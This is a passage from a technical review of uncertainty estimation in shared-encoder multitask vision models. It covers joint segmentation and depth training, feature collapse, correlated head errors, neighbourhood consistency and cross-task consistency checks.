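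The gain almost disappears on room labels, where it is never more than 0.011. For distances, Landgraf and colleagues report no significant difference in the quality of the uncertainty. The differences are small, but the joint model did slightly worse in all four comparisons on room images. When the dropout rate was raised to 50%, the specialist distance network's root-mean-square error on street scenes rose from 7.5 to 21.6, while the joint model's was 8.3. The joint model's uncertainty was much better in that case, but mostly because the specialist had failed.

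### Whether the joint model just flags more pixels

A model can catch more errors by marking more pixels as uncertain, so we need to know how many correct pixels it flagged too. The published figures don't include this number, but we can work it out from two other scores in the comparison. One is the share of certain pixels that are accurate, $A$. The other, $P$, is the share of all pixels that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain. With $U$ for the share of errors flagged, the share of all pixels that are accurate and certain is

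$$\frac{P}{1+\dfrac{1-A}{A}\cdot\dfrac{U}{1-U}}.$$

For the single SegFormer, $A$ is 0.882, $U$ is 0.395 and $P$ is 0.797, which gives 0.733. The other three groups follow from the definitions. For 1,000 pixels of a street scene, the approximate counts are:

| | SegFormer | SegDepthFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, not flagged | 733 | 726 |
| Correct, flagged | 105 | 105 |
| Wrong, flagged | 64 | 100 |
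| Wrong, not flagged | 98 | 69 |

Per 1,000 pixels, the joint model flags about 36 more than the specialist, and nearly all of these are errors, so false alarms do not increase. It makes about 7 more errors but leaves about 30% fewer unflagged. The same calculation for ten heads and for ten networks also shows no increase in false alarms, so the gain is not a side effect of where the threshold falls.

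These counts are exact only if the scores pool all the pixels, and approximate if the scores are averages over images. When the threshold is each image's median uncertainty, half of the pixels should be unflagged. The calculation gives 49% for the joint model's scores at that threshold.

However, the counts imply that 16% to 17% of the labels are wrong, while networks with this mIoU usually get well over 90% of the labelled pixels in Cityscapes right. The difference may arise because pixels without a correct label, such as those showing the camera car's own bonnet, count as errors. It is unclear from the description of the scores whether they do. If they do, part of the gain may come from higher uncertainty on the bonnet and similar areas, which would be less useful to an operator than warnings about mislabelled pedestrians.

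### Larger and smaller encoders

*Efficient Multi-task Uncertainties for Joint Semantic Segmentation and Monocular Depth Estimation* (Landgraf, Hillemann and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison for ensembles of ten complete networks, with a smaller and a larger encoder. The table shows the results for street labels, again with separate training first.

| Encoder | mIoU | Share of errors flagged | Expected calibration error |
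|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.689 → 0.651 | 0.486 → 0.634 | 0.037 → 0.045 |
| Medium | 0.784 → 0.755 | 0.416 → 0.609 | 0.033 → 0.015 |
| Large | 0.809 → 0.789 | 0.435 → 0.657 | 0.032 → 0.037 |

The gain in flagged errors appeared with all three encoders, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in one training run. On room labels, the gain was again close to zero, at 0.002 for the small encoder and 0.012 for the large one.

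Joint training halved the calibration error with the medium encoder but increased it slightly with the other two. With dropout sampling at 20%, the error rose from 0.007 to 0.020. On street labels, joint training helped to separate wrong answers from right ones, but it did not reliably make the stated confidence more accurate.

The reason for the gain is unclear. Landgraf and colleagues suggest that learning several tasks together can help a model to quantify its uncertainty, but they did not test how. Lower accuracy is not enough to explain the gain, because the specialists with the small encoder were much less accurate than the joint networks with the medium one (an mIoU of 0.689 compared with 0.755) and still flagged a smaller share of their errors. The second task may also keep the encoder from fitting the training labels too closely, which would make the model less confident where the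 labels are hard to predict. If so, we might expect a similar gain on room images, where the training set is much smaller, but there was none. A useful control would be to train the labelling network together with a task unrelated to distance.

The paper gives no margin of error for any of its accuracy or uncertainty scores. It reports an mIoU of 0.763 on street scenes for the medium-sized joint network in a comparison with other researchers' models, but 0.738 elsewhere. That difference is almost as large as the accuracy gap between joint and separate training. The gain in flagged errors is much larger, but the small differences on room images and distances could easily be noise.

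The specialists were also less independent than they could have been, because all the encoders, including those of the ten replicates, started from the same ImageNet-pretrained weights. The replicates differed in the random initialization of their heads and in the order, cropping, resizing and flipping of the training images. Specialists with different pretraining might disagree more and give better warnings, but the comparison doesn't test this.

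### Fog and rain

Landgraf and colleagues also tested the joint model on street scenes with simulated fog and rain, without training it on either, and compared one network with ten. They didn't run this test on the specialists, so we don't know whether the joint model keeps its advantage over them in bad weather, when a warning would matter most.

Using ten joint networks instead of one helped flag labelling errors more in thick fog and heavy rain than on clear streets. On clear streets, ten networks flagged 60.9% of these errors and one flagged 59.2%. In the thickest fog, the figures were 64.4% and 59.3%. For distances, the advantage of ten networks grew from 2 percentage points on clear streets to 5 in the thickest fog. In the heaviest rain, ten networks flagged 75.6% of the labelling errors and one flagged 67.1%, but the extra networks made almost no difference for distances. The advantage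 for labels in heavy rain remained when the share of errors flagged was averaged over all possible thresholds, at 79.4% for ten networks and 75.9% for one.

The single network flagged the same share of errors in thick fog as on clear streets, although its mIoU fell from 0.738 to 0.609. The threshold for flagging a pixel is the average uncertainty of its image, so if fog doubled the uncertainty of every pixel, the threshold would double too and the same pixels would be flagged. The score therefore measures only whether the errors are among the more uncertain pixels of their own image. Testing whether an operator could use the model's uncertainty to identify whole images as unreliable would require a fixed threshold, chosen on clear images and kept in the fog.

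Landgraf and colleagues suggest that the single network's score stayed stable because the growing number of errors hid a decline in the uncertainty. Their other scores support this. Among the pixels that counted as certain, the share with correct labels fell from 91.3% to 87.5%.

### Errors in both tasks at the same pixel

Like per-task calibration, these scores all measure one task at a time, so they don't show how often the label and the distance are wrong together.

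For the single joint network on clear streets, the calculation above gives about 69 unflagged wrong labels per 1,000 pixels. The same calculation gives about 200 unflagged wrong distances. If both scores cover the same pixels, the number of pixels with both errors could range from 0, if the errors never overlap, to about 69, if they overlap as much as possible. If the errors are independent, the number is about 14.

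Joint training could plausibly increase the overlap, because both heads use the same representation, but it could also reduce it by making the model more uncertain about the labels. Counting such pixels for the joint model and for the two specialists would show whether sharing an encoder makes joint failure more common. Both datasets provide the labels and distances needed for this count.

### Related tests from 2025 and 2026

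Few researchers have followed up the comparison. In *EMUFormer*, Landgraf, Hillemann and colleagues (2026) write that, to their knowledge, only their own 2024 work had examined uncertainty in joint labelling and distance estimation. The related *EvidMTL* (2025) trained one model on NYUv2 to output an uncertainty for each of the same two tasks, and reports better uncertainty estimates than conventional approaches on indoor scenes from another dataset.

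More recent work has changed the encoder. Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich (2026), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation*, started from the encoder of SAM2, a foundation model for dividing images into regions. They added a new head for labelling pixels and trained both parts on Cityscapes or NYUv2. They then compared the resulting model with four ways of improving its uncertainty:

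- dropout sampling with ten runs
- ten heads on one encoder
- averaging over flipped and resized copies of the image
- evidential learning, in which the network outputs an amount of evidence for each class

The table gives the share of labelling errors that each method flags. The threshold is each image's median uncertainty, so every method flags half of the pixels, and random flagging would catch about 50% of the errors. The figures can't be compared with the earlier ones, which use the mean as the threshold.

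| | Clear streets | Fog | Rain | Rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 76.2% | 80.1% | 80.9% | 81.3% |
| Dropout sampling | 80.2% | 81.4% | 78.3% | 77.3% |
| Ten heads, one encoder | 91.7% | 89.5% | 83.2% | 80.0% |
| Flipped and resized copies | 81.3% | 77.4% | 83.9% | 77.1% |
| Evidential learning | 51.1% | 67.1% | 75.1% | 74.5% |

Ten heads did best on clear streets by a wide margin and kept most of that advantage in fog, but lost it on room images, as in the 2024 experiments. They also lowered the mIoU on clear streets from 76.6% to 74.4% and took about five times as long per image.

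The heads were better at flagging but worse calibrated in bad weather. Their expected calibration error was lower than the single network's on clear streets (0.7% compared with 1.0%) but higher in fog (4.8% compared with 3.1%) and rain (7.1% compared with 5.1%). An operator could use the heads to find the most doubtful pixels in fog, but there is more reason to be careful about taking their probabilities literally.

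Landgraf, Hinz and Ulrich trained their models only to label pixels and did not include an ensemble of complete networks. Their results show that heads sharing one powerful encoder can produce uncertainty estimates that help identify their errors. They do not show whether adding a second task, or giving each head its own encoder, would have improved those estimates.

The other recent test covers many more tasks but includes no specialist models. Kalampalikis and colleagues compared ways of calibrating a network they trained on the CelebA photo collection to predict 40 face attributes. One way was to fit a separate temperature for each attribute. In the best version of their own method, the network's final layer acts as the calibrator and learns more slowly than the rest. The table gives averages over the 40 tasks. The Brier score is the average squared difference between predicted probabilities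 and actual outcomes, so lower is better.

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 89.9% | 0.16 | 6.6% |
| 40 separate temperatures | 89.9% | 0.15 | 4.4% |
| Network and calibration trained together | 90.8% | 0.14 | 5.8% |

Fitting a separate temperature for each of the 40 attributes gave the lowest calibration error and added only 40 numbers to the model. Joint training gave more accurate predictions, and it had a lower Brier score than the separate temperatures on 32 of the attributes. The separate temperatures require held-out data with labels for every attribute, and collecting those labels takes more work as the number of tasks grows.

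These results show that developers can improve the calibration of a shared model's tasks after training, without giving any task its own network. They can't show whether sharing caused the miscalibration. To test that, someone would have to train 40 specialists on the same photographs, one per attribute, and compare each one's calibration with the shared network's on that attribute.

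## How an error in the shared representation reaches every task

Calibrating a head after training can correct its general overconfidence, but it can't recover information the encoder has discarded. Suppose a pale trailer lies on its side across a road, and the encoder gives it the same representation as empty concrete. The segmentation head labels the trailer "road" with confidence 0.98, as it does for real concrete. The depth head predicts the distance at which the road surface would be, with the usual small variance.

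Let $h(x)$ be the representation of input $x$, and let $g_m$ be the function computed by head $m$. If two inputs $x$ and $x'$ have the same representation, then

$$h(x)=h(x')\quad\Rightarrow\quad g_m(h(x))=g_m(h(x'))\ \text{ for every } m.$$

The same is true of anything else computed from the representation, including confidences, predicted variances and the spread between heads. A hundred more heads would each give the same output for the trailer as for the concrete.

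Two representations that are close but not identical cause nearly the same problem. If they are a distance $\varepsilon$ apart, and no head's output changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input, then each head's two outputs differ by at most $L\varepsilon$. The standard deviation across heads also changes by at most $L\varepsilon$. With $L=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, if the heads' outputs have a standard deviation of 0.10 on concrete, their standard deviation on the trailer is at most 0.20.

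### Feature collapse

Researchers call this feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it in networks that end in a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. The Gaussian process measures this distance between representations, so the network's uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs depends on the encoder keeping them apart from familiar ones.

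In the simplest example, the network had to separate two clusters of points in a plane. Its encoder mapped the whole plane onto a line, and a point that had been far from both clusters ended up in the same place as one of them. The Gaussian process would then make a confident prediction for that point.

One cause is that training on labels does little to make an encoder keep information the labels don't depend on. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) explains that a network can do better on its training data by using misleading correlations and discarding much of the rest of the input, and can then miss changes in what it discarded. Gaussian processes add a second cause, because their training objective includes a penalty that shrinks as the representations of the training points bunch together, which directly rewards collapse.

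The usual remedy is to make the encoder roughly preserve distances:

$$a\,\|x-x'\|\;\le\;\|h(x)-h(x')\|\;\le\;b\,\|x-x'\|,\qquad 0<a\le b.$$

The lower bound prevents collapse, and the upper bound stops small changes in the input from causing large jumps. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, for the lower bound. They used spectral normalization, which limits how far a layer can stretch its input, for the upper bound. They trained two designs on CIFAR-10 and measured how well each design's uncertainty distinguished CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of house numbers.

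| Design | AUROC without the constraint | AUROC with it |
|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | 0.498 | 0.959 |
| GPDNN | 0.876 | 0.958 |

The unconstrained SV-DKL network labelled 93.6% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly but was no better than chance at recognising house numbers as unfamiliar, so high accuracy does not rule out collapse. The table probably overstates the effect of the constraint, because the constrained networks also had a different architecture.

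*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that constraints of this kind reduced feature collapse, but mostly through the architecture's residual connections. Training the network to reconstruct its input, another proposed remedy, did not stop features irrelevant to the labels from collapsing. Keeping such features can also hurt performance. A network trained on plain digits did worse on coloured ones when its encoder had to represent colour.

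Developers can test for collapse if they have examples of unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) measures how densely the training data fill the space around each representation. If an unfamiliar input has collapsed onto a familiar one, the two share a representation and must have the same density. The densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlapped when the encoder was unconstrained. Constraining the encoder removed the overlap, which rules out collapse among the inputs tested. The overlap in the unconstrained encoder does not prove collapse, because different representations can have equal density.

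A more recent method avoids retraining. Classifiers tend to give all inputs of one class nearly the same representation in their last layers, which researchers call neural collapse. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses measures of neural collapse to find an earlier layer that still distinguishes inputs, and estimates the uncertainty from there. In a multitask model, this could provide a check that doesn't depend on the final shared representation, although an earlier layer can lose information too.

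### Whether more tasks reduce collapse

These methods were developed for single-task networks, and there is a good argument that joint training makes collapse less likely. An encoder can merge two training inputs without raising its loss only if every task has the same answer for both. For example, a network that only labels pixels could merge a lorry 10 metres away with one 40 metres away, but if it also had to estimate distance, merging them would raise its loss.

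This may partly explain why Landgraf and colleagues' joint model flagged so many more labelling errors on street scenes, though they did not examine its representation, and the gain almost disappeared on room images. The protection also covers only differences that occur in the training data and matter to at least one task. If no training image contains an overturned trailer, the training loss never penalises the encoder for confusing one with concrete.

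### Heads that agree because they repeat one mistake

When several heads give consistent answers, each answer looks like evidence for the others. The strength of that evidence depends on where the heads' errors come from. Suppose 10% of the road sections ahead of a car contain an obstacle, each of three heads misses 10% of obstacles, and no head reports an obstacle on a clear road. After one head reports a clear road, the probability of an obstacle falls from 10% to 1.1%. The table shows the probability after all three heads report one.

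| Cause of the missed obstacles | All three heads miss an obstacle | Obstacle present after three "clear" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors in the heads | 0.1% | 0.011% |
| Collapse for 2% of obstacles, otherwise independent | 2.05% | 0.23% |
| Always the shared representation | 10% | 1.1% |

In the last row, the second and third heads do not reduce the risk. In the middle row they reduce it somewhat, but an operator who assumed the heads were independent would underestimate it by a factor of about 20. Adding more heads would hardly help, because the encoder turns 2% of obstacles into empty road, which keeps the risk above 0.22% however many heads agree.

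Heads for different tasks can agree on the same error because they share an encoder. If the encoder represents a trailer as road, one head may label it "road" while another gives the distance of the road surface, and a consistency check would find no conflict. Evidence from outside the encoder, such as a radar echo processed by a separate network, would be more useful than the output of another head, though separate models can also make correlated errors.

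### Changing the shared parts of a scientific model

The most direct way to show that tasks depend on a shared part of a model is to change that part and observe the effect on each task. *A foundation model for energy and radiation systems* (Roy, Tripura and colleagues, 2026) reports several experiments of this kind on a model called GEODE. GEODE predicts the flow in a cavity with a moving lid, the worldwide radiation dose from cosmic rays, and the stress in a deformed metal part. Each task has its own input and output stages, with three shared layers between them. Each shared layer has eight components, called experts, and a gate sets how much weight each task gives to each expert.

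In the first layer, the three tasks rely mainly on different experts. In the second and third layers, all three put almost all their weight on the same experts. Roy and colleagues tested whether these routes matter by forcing each task to use another task's main experts. The error for cavity flow was 0.7% on its own route and 88% and 71% on the other two. Because the routes differ only in the first layer, the test shows that the choice of expert there is important, but not what an error in the shared deeper experts would do.

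Their attempts to add a fourth task, predicting flow in a heat exchanger, give better evidence. The table shows the median error on the three original tasks.

| | Cavity flow | Radiation dose | Metal stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.755% | 0.031% | 0.399% |
| Gate retrained for the new task | 22.6% | 0.306% | 6.0% |
| All parameters retrained for the new task | 16.4% | 0.905% | 5.65% |

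Retraining the gate, which is only a little over 1% of the model, made performance on all three tasks 10 to 30 times worse. A bad change to one shared part can therefore damage performance on every task. Roy and colleagues avoided this by freezing the original model and training a new input stage, output stage and gate for the heat exchanger, which left the predictions for the original tasks unchanged. However, freezing the shared layers also preserves any errors already in them.

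A task's own parts of the model can sometimes compensate for a bad shared part. Roy and colleagues replaced the trained experts with random ones and trained the new task's own parts around them. For the heat exchanger, the error rose only from 0.719% to 0.790%. But for a fifth task, predicting the flow of coolant between fuel rods, the model learned the overall temperature in only one of three runs with random experts, compared with all three runs with trained ones. The connections that GEODE gives each task around the experts may have helped, and heads on an ordinary shared encoder don't have them.

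Other experiments suggest that the common route is not essential. When Roy and colleagues presented the cavity problem through a new input stage and gate, the model came to use different experts in all three layers and was similarly accurate. Replacing the experts with an ordinary network raised the cavity error to 4.75%, but two more training runs of the unmodified model gave 2.87% and 1.97%. The effects on the other two tasks were within the variation between runs.

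GEODE can't show whether a shared error produces false confirmation. Its three tasks have different inputs, so they can't all be wrong about the same case, and the experiments measured accuracy but not uncertainty. A suitable test would disturb one shared component in a model whose heads all take the same image as input, then check whether the heads' errors coincide and whether their confidence falls.

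### Lost uncertainty in a chain of models

A vision model's outputs often go to another program, which may receive only the answers. Chatterjee, Buyukates and Ghosh (2026), in *Tell Me How Sure You Are*, tested the effect of passing on the uncertainty too. In one experiment, seven separately trained networks each judged one feature of a skin lesion, such as irregular streaks. A language model then used their findings to decide whether the lesion was malignant. It judged each case from the same findings, with and without the networks' confidences.

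The confidences usually helped. They raised Qwen3-32B's score from 0.505 to 0.596, where 1 is perfect, but made almost no difference to Phi-4's. The gains were larger when the models identified scenes from attributes scored by an image model. Assigning the same scores to the wrong attributes removed most or all of the gain, so the models were using the values themselves.

The upstream uncertainty also helped predict which final answers were wrong. A simple classifier trained on it had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.82 for scenes, based on only 80 images, and about 0.63 to 0.65 for skin lesions. For birds described by human observers, the observers' stated certainty predicted errors little or no better than chance.

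The final model's own uncertainty did not follow the same pattern. The table gives its average entropy on the skin lesions, first without and then with the upstream confidences. A prediction split evenly between the two diagnoses has an entropy of about 0.69.

| Answer without → with confidences | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 0.674 → 0.686 | 0.632 → 0.677 |
| Right → wrong | 0.684 → 0.685 | 0.689 → 0.680 |
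| Right → right | 0.450 → 0.474 | 0.241 → 0.269 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0.588 → 0.607 | 0.241 → 0.323 |

When adding the confidences corrected an answer, the average entropy rose slightly. The last two rows for Qwen2-VL are more worrying because, without the confidences, its average entropy was no higher for answers it got wrong both times than for those it got right both times. With the confidences, the two averages differed, so some of the upstream uncertainty may have reached its output.

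Chatterjee and colleagues point out that there is no reason to expect a simple relation between the two uncertainties. For example, an uncertain finding matters little if the other six settle the diagnosis. Still, an operator who sees only the last model's entropy misses warnings from earlier in the chain, so it seems worth recording the earlier models' confidences alongside the final answer. Recording them would not help with feature collapse, because those confidences would already be too high.

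The final model may also fail to detect a faulty question from an earlier component, such as a list of diagnoses that omits the right one. Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, created a similar situation by replacing the correct option in multiple-choice questions about medical images with "None of the options is correct". Across 12 vision-language models, accuracy collapsed but uncertainty barely changed. However, uncertainty on the original question did help predict which answers would fail after the replacement.

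### Failures that fall on the same people

If several organisations build on the same component, its errors may reach the same person many times. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) defines outcome homogenization as the extent to which particular people or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. If one lender wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant can try another, but this doesn't help when all the lenders' systems make the same mistake.

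Experiments on standard fairness datasets showed that sharing training data reliably concentrated failures on the same people, and that the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for demographic groups. The results for shared foundation models were mixed. They depended heavily on how the researchers had adapted the model to each task, so building on a common encoder does not always concentrate failures in this way.

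The experiments demonstrated these effects on benchmark data but did not follow real applicants, so they do not show whether shared models are shutting people out of jobs or credit. The argument that they are is plausible, but testing it would require decisions about the same people from several organisations and information about which components their systems share.

### Comparing neighbours across encoders

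A faulty representation can sometimes be detected before any head uses it. Park, Julistiono and colleagues (2023), in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models*, define the reliability of an input's representation as how well the best possible heads for a range of tasks perform on that input, on average. Measuring this directly requires the tasks and their correct answers, so they estimate it by comparing several encoders.

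Comparing the representations number by number does not show whether they would lead to different predictions. One encoder might represent an image as (1, 0) and another as (0, 1) only because its whole space is rotated by 90 degrees. Heads trained on the two representations could still make the same predictions. Park and colleagues prove that representations can differ by any amount while the best heads make identical predictions.

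They compare neighbours instead, because rotating a space does not change which points are close together. The method has four steps:

1. Train $M$ encoders and choose a set of reference images from their training data.
2. For the image being checked, find its $k$ nearest reference images according to each encoder.
3. For each pair of encoders, divide the number of neighbours on both lists by the number on at least one.
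4. Add up these values and divide by $M^2$.

If $N_i(x)$ is the list of neighbours from encoder $i$, the score, called neighbourhood consistency, is

$$\mathrm{NC}_k(x)=\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i<j}\frac{|N_i(x)\cap N_j(x)|}{|N_i(x)\cup N_j(x)|}.$$

Suppose an input's nearest neighbours are A, B, C, D in one encoder; A, B, C, E in a second; and A, B, F, G in a third. The three overlaps are 3/5, 2/6 and 2/6, so the score is 0.14. Identical lists would give the maximum for three encoders, 0.33. A picture of a fox might score low if one encoder places it among dogs and another among cats. The picture would still have close neighbours in each encoder, so checking only one encoder would not reveal the problem.

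The theory behind the score concerns a reference image that is close to the input in every encoder. If the distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the heads' outputs change by at most $L$ times the change in their inputs, and their predictions for the reference image have a standard deviation of $\sigma_r$, then the variance of their predictions for the input is at most

$$(\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon+\sigma_r)^2.$$

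With $L=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\sigma_r=0.2$, the standard deviation is at most 0.34. This limits how much the heads disagree, but they could still all be wrong, so we need to test whether the score predicts accuracy.

Park and colleagues trained ten encoders with different random starts for each combination of training method, network size and dataset. They used 5,000 reference images and 100 neighbours. Each task was to distinguish two classes in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, with a new linear head for every possible pair. The table gives the rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) between each score and reliability, measured by the heads' Brier scores, for one training method, SimCLR, with the smaller network on CIFAR-10.

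| Score | Correlation with reliability |
|---|---|
| Neighbourhood consistency | 0.33 |
| Distance to the nearest reference image | 0.25 |
| Length of the representation vector | 0.24 |
| Direct comparison of representations | −0.05 |

A correlation of 0.33 means that the score correctly ranks the reliability of two randomly chosen images about two times in three, which is useful but far from decisive. Across all tests where the encoders and heads used the same dataset, neighbourhood consistency had correlations between 0.17 and 0.42 and was the best of the four scores in 22 of 24 comparisons. The other scores sometimes had negative correlations. The results were less convincing when the encoders came from a different dataset. With SimCLR encoders trained on TinyImageNet and tested on CIFAR-10, the length of the vector predicted reliability better than neighbourhood consistency did.

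Neighbour comparison, like disagreement between networks, misses errors that all the encoders share, and the ten encoders in each group had the same design and training data. The score is also an average over tasks, so it can't show whether the label or the distance is in doubt.

Training ten encoders also removes much of the saving from sharing one. For developers with a single encoder, Park and colleagues propose making slightly altered copies by adding random noise to its weights. If the noise is too weak, every copy finds the same neighbours, and if it is too strong, the neighbours become random. They therefore choose the noise level at which the scores vary most between images, which requires no labels. They report that this version also tracks reliability. However, the copies all inherit the original encoder's training, so a collapse that persists after small changes to the weights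 will appear in every copy.

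## Checking the answers to different tasks against each other

Comparing heads, networks or encoders requires training several of them. With a single model, a program can instead check whether the answers to different tasks are consistent, because geometry and physics relate those answers.

For example, a program can use a depth map to calculate which way each surface faces. If three neighbouring pixels show the points $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ in space, the surface there faces in the direction

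$$n \propto (p_2-p_1)\times(p_3-p_1).$$

Suppose the predicted depths put the points at (0, 0, 2), (0.1, 0, 2.1) and (0, 0.1, 2) metres. The formula gives a surface normal in the direction (−1, 0, 1), which is 45 degrees from the camera axis. If another head directly predicts that the surface is perpendicular to that axis, the two answers differ by 45 degrees, so at least one of them must be off by 22.5 degrees or more.

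This check can detect only some errors in the depth map. Multiplying all the distances by 1.2 leaves the surface directions unchanged, so a depth map whose distances are all 20% too long would pass.

### A graph of tasks

Zamir, Sax and colleagues extended this idea to many tasks in *Robust Learning Through Cross-Task Consistency* (2020) and had networks learn the relations between them. They used ten kinds of image, including ordinary photographs, depth maps, surface directions, edges and segmentation labels. They arranged these in a graph where each node is a kind of image and each arrow is a separate network that converts one kind into another. Two routes with the same start and end should give the same result. For example, converting a photograph directly into surface directions should give the same result as converting it first into depth and then into surface directions.

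Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the networks that predict tasks 1 and 2 from a photograph $x$, let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be the correct answers, and let $g_{12}$ convert an answer to task 1 into an answer to task 2. The basic training loss is

$$|f_1(x)-y_1|+|g_{12}(f_1(x))-f_2(x)|+|f_2(x)-y_2|.$$

The middle term penalises conflict between the two routes. Training both networks at once takes a lot of computation, and a learned conversion is never perfect. Zamir and colleagues therefore derived a loss for training one network at a time:

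$$|f_1(x)-y_1|+|g_{12}(f_1(x))-g_{12}(y_1)|.$$

The second term needs no labels for task 2 and is zero whenever the prediction is correct, even if the conversion is poor. They first trained every network in the ordinary way, then added short routes and finally longer ones.

The remaining conflict can serve as a warning. For task $k$, the consistency energy of an image compares the direct prediction with the predictions that go through each of the other tasks:

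$$\mathrm{Energy}_k(x)=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i\neq k}\frac{|g_{ik}(f_i(x))-f_k(x)|-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of that route's conflict over the dataset. Suppose one route conflicts with the direct prediction by 12 degrees, with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3, and a second route conflicts by 7 degrees, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 4. The two terms are 2 and 0.5, so the energy is 1.25. The energy can be calculated for a new image without knowing the correct answers.

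On test images of indoor scenes like those in the training data, the energy correlated with the actual error at 0.67, so it explained a little under half of the variance. It also distinguished indoor scenes from outdoor driving scenes and images from the video game Doom, with an AUROC of 0.95 (the abstract of the conference version gives 0.99). The comparison method scored 0.51, about the same as guessing. These are large changes of scene, so the result doesn't show how well the energy would detect subtler ones.

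Zamir and colleagues also found that a multitask model with one shared encoder had much higher energy than the networks trained for consistency. This counts against the claim by Kendall and colleagues that a single model ensures agreement between its outputs. Heads on one encoder can still conflict, so the check can still be useful for a shared model.

### Two consistent answers that are both wrong

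The check fails when two answers share a large error and differ only slightly. Suppose a road ahead rises at 10 degrees, but the shared encoder represents it as flat. If we calculate the road's slope once from the depth head's prediction and once from the surface-direction head's, both results can be close to zero, so the check finds no conflict.

| | Slope from depth | Slope from surface direction | Conflict | Larger error |
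|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads on the faulty representation | 0.5° | −0.3° | 0.8° | 10.3° |
| Two separate networks, one of them wrong | 0.5° | 8.0° | 7.5° | 9.5° |

The heads' shared error of −10 degrees cancels when their answers are compared, as it does in the spread of several heads on one task, leaving only their private errors of 0.5 and −0.3 degrees. An alarm set at 3 degrees would catch the separate networks' error but miss the heads' error. If feature collapse caused the shared error, checking any other relation between tasks that the heads compute from that representation would miss it too.

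### Several routes from one image

Zamir and colleagues found that the errors of different routes were uncorrelated enough that combining the routes looked promising. Yeo, Kar and Zamir did this in *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles* (2021). Their method first uses fixed formulas to convert a photograph into seven other images, which they call middle domains. These include greyscale, blurred and sharpened versions, and an edge drawing, which changes little when the photograph gets darker. A separate network makes a prediction from each middle domain, and an eighth network uses the original photograph.

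Each network outputs an estimate $\hat z$ and a scale $b$ for its likely error. Networks are often overconfident on distorted images, so Yeo and colleagues trained them further on images with added noise and blur. This extra stage teaches the network to match $b$ to its actual error, while keeping $\hat z$ close to what it was. The final prediction is a weighted average:

$$\hat z_{\text{merged}}=\frac{\sum_j \hat z_j/b_j^2}{\sum_j 1/b_j^2}.$$

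If one route estimates 5 metres with $b=0.1$ and another estimates 8 metres with $b=0.3$, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the result is 5.3 metres. If the scales were swapped, the result would be 7.7 metres. The accuracy of the merged estimate therefore depends on the bad routes having high uncertainty.

Yeo and colleagues tested the method on indoor images with eleven kinds of distortion not used in training. For surface direction, depth and shading, the merged prediction had lower errors than a deep ensemble of the same size. The most useful route depended on the distortion. For noise it was the route through the blurred image, and for changes in contrast it was the one through the sharpened image. A single network that received all the middle domains as inputs did worse than the merged prediction, so keeping the routes separate seems to matter.

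They also tested adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image calculated to cause errors. The table gives the average errors, multiplied by 100, under the strongest attack.

| | Surface direction | Shading | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 14.37 | 34.40 | 9.80 |
| Deep ensemble | 15.65 | 34.98 | 10.52 |
| Merged routes | 12.77 | 22.01 | 6.75 |

Under this attack, the deep ensemble did slightly worse than one network. The advantage of separate routes was smaller elsewhere. Under the weakest attack, the error for surface direction was 7.49 for the deep ensemble and 7.60 for the merged routes. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, the usual error score was 76.2 for one network, 70.4 for a deep ensemble and 67.9 for middle domains.

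These results concern accuracy more than warnings, but they also show that under heavy noise, the deep ensemble's predictions got much worse without a corresponding increase in disagreement among its members. Routes through different images are a plausible remedy, although they need as many networks as the ensemble does. All the routes also start from the same photograph, so none of them can recover information the camera did not record.

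### Running a simulation forwards and back

A more recent check uses a relation between two tasks that one network performs. In *Round-Trip Consistency*, Scheinker (2026) trained a model to predict either the next or the previous state of a physical simulation, depending on a direction setting. The main test used simulations of magnetohydrodynamics, the flow of electrically conducting fluids such as plasma. Scheinker trained the model on 500 simulations of 100 steps each and tested it on 50 others.

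To check a prediction $i$ steps ahead, the program runs the model forwards $i$ steps and then backwards $i$ steps, and compares the result with the known starting state. The model uses two consecutive states as input, so the mismatch is

$$C_i=\tfrac12\left[\mathrm{MSE}(z_{t-1},\tilde z_{t-1})+\mathrm{MSE}(z_t,\tilde z_t)\right],$$

where $z$ is a real state in compressed form, $\tilde z$ is the state after the round trip, and MSE is the mean squared error. The check roughly doubles the computation. Its great advantage over comparing two heads is that one side of the comparison is real data. Both directions use the same weights, but an error they have in common will show up unless the backward run undoes it.

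The mismatch closely tracked the actual error, with a rank correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 among predictions the same number of steps ahead. Scheinker fitted a formula on the training simulations to convert the mismatch into a predicted error. For 95% of the test predictions, the actual error was within a factor of 1.29 of the predicted one. With a formula that used only the number of steps, the factor was 1.92. Discarding the 20% of predictions with the highest predicted error lowered the average error by 15%, compared with 5% when discarding by number of steps alone.

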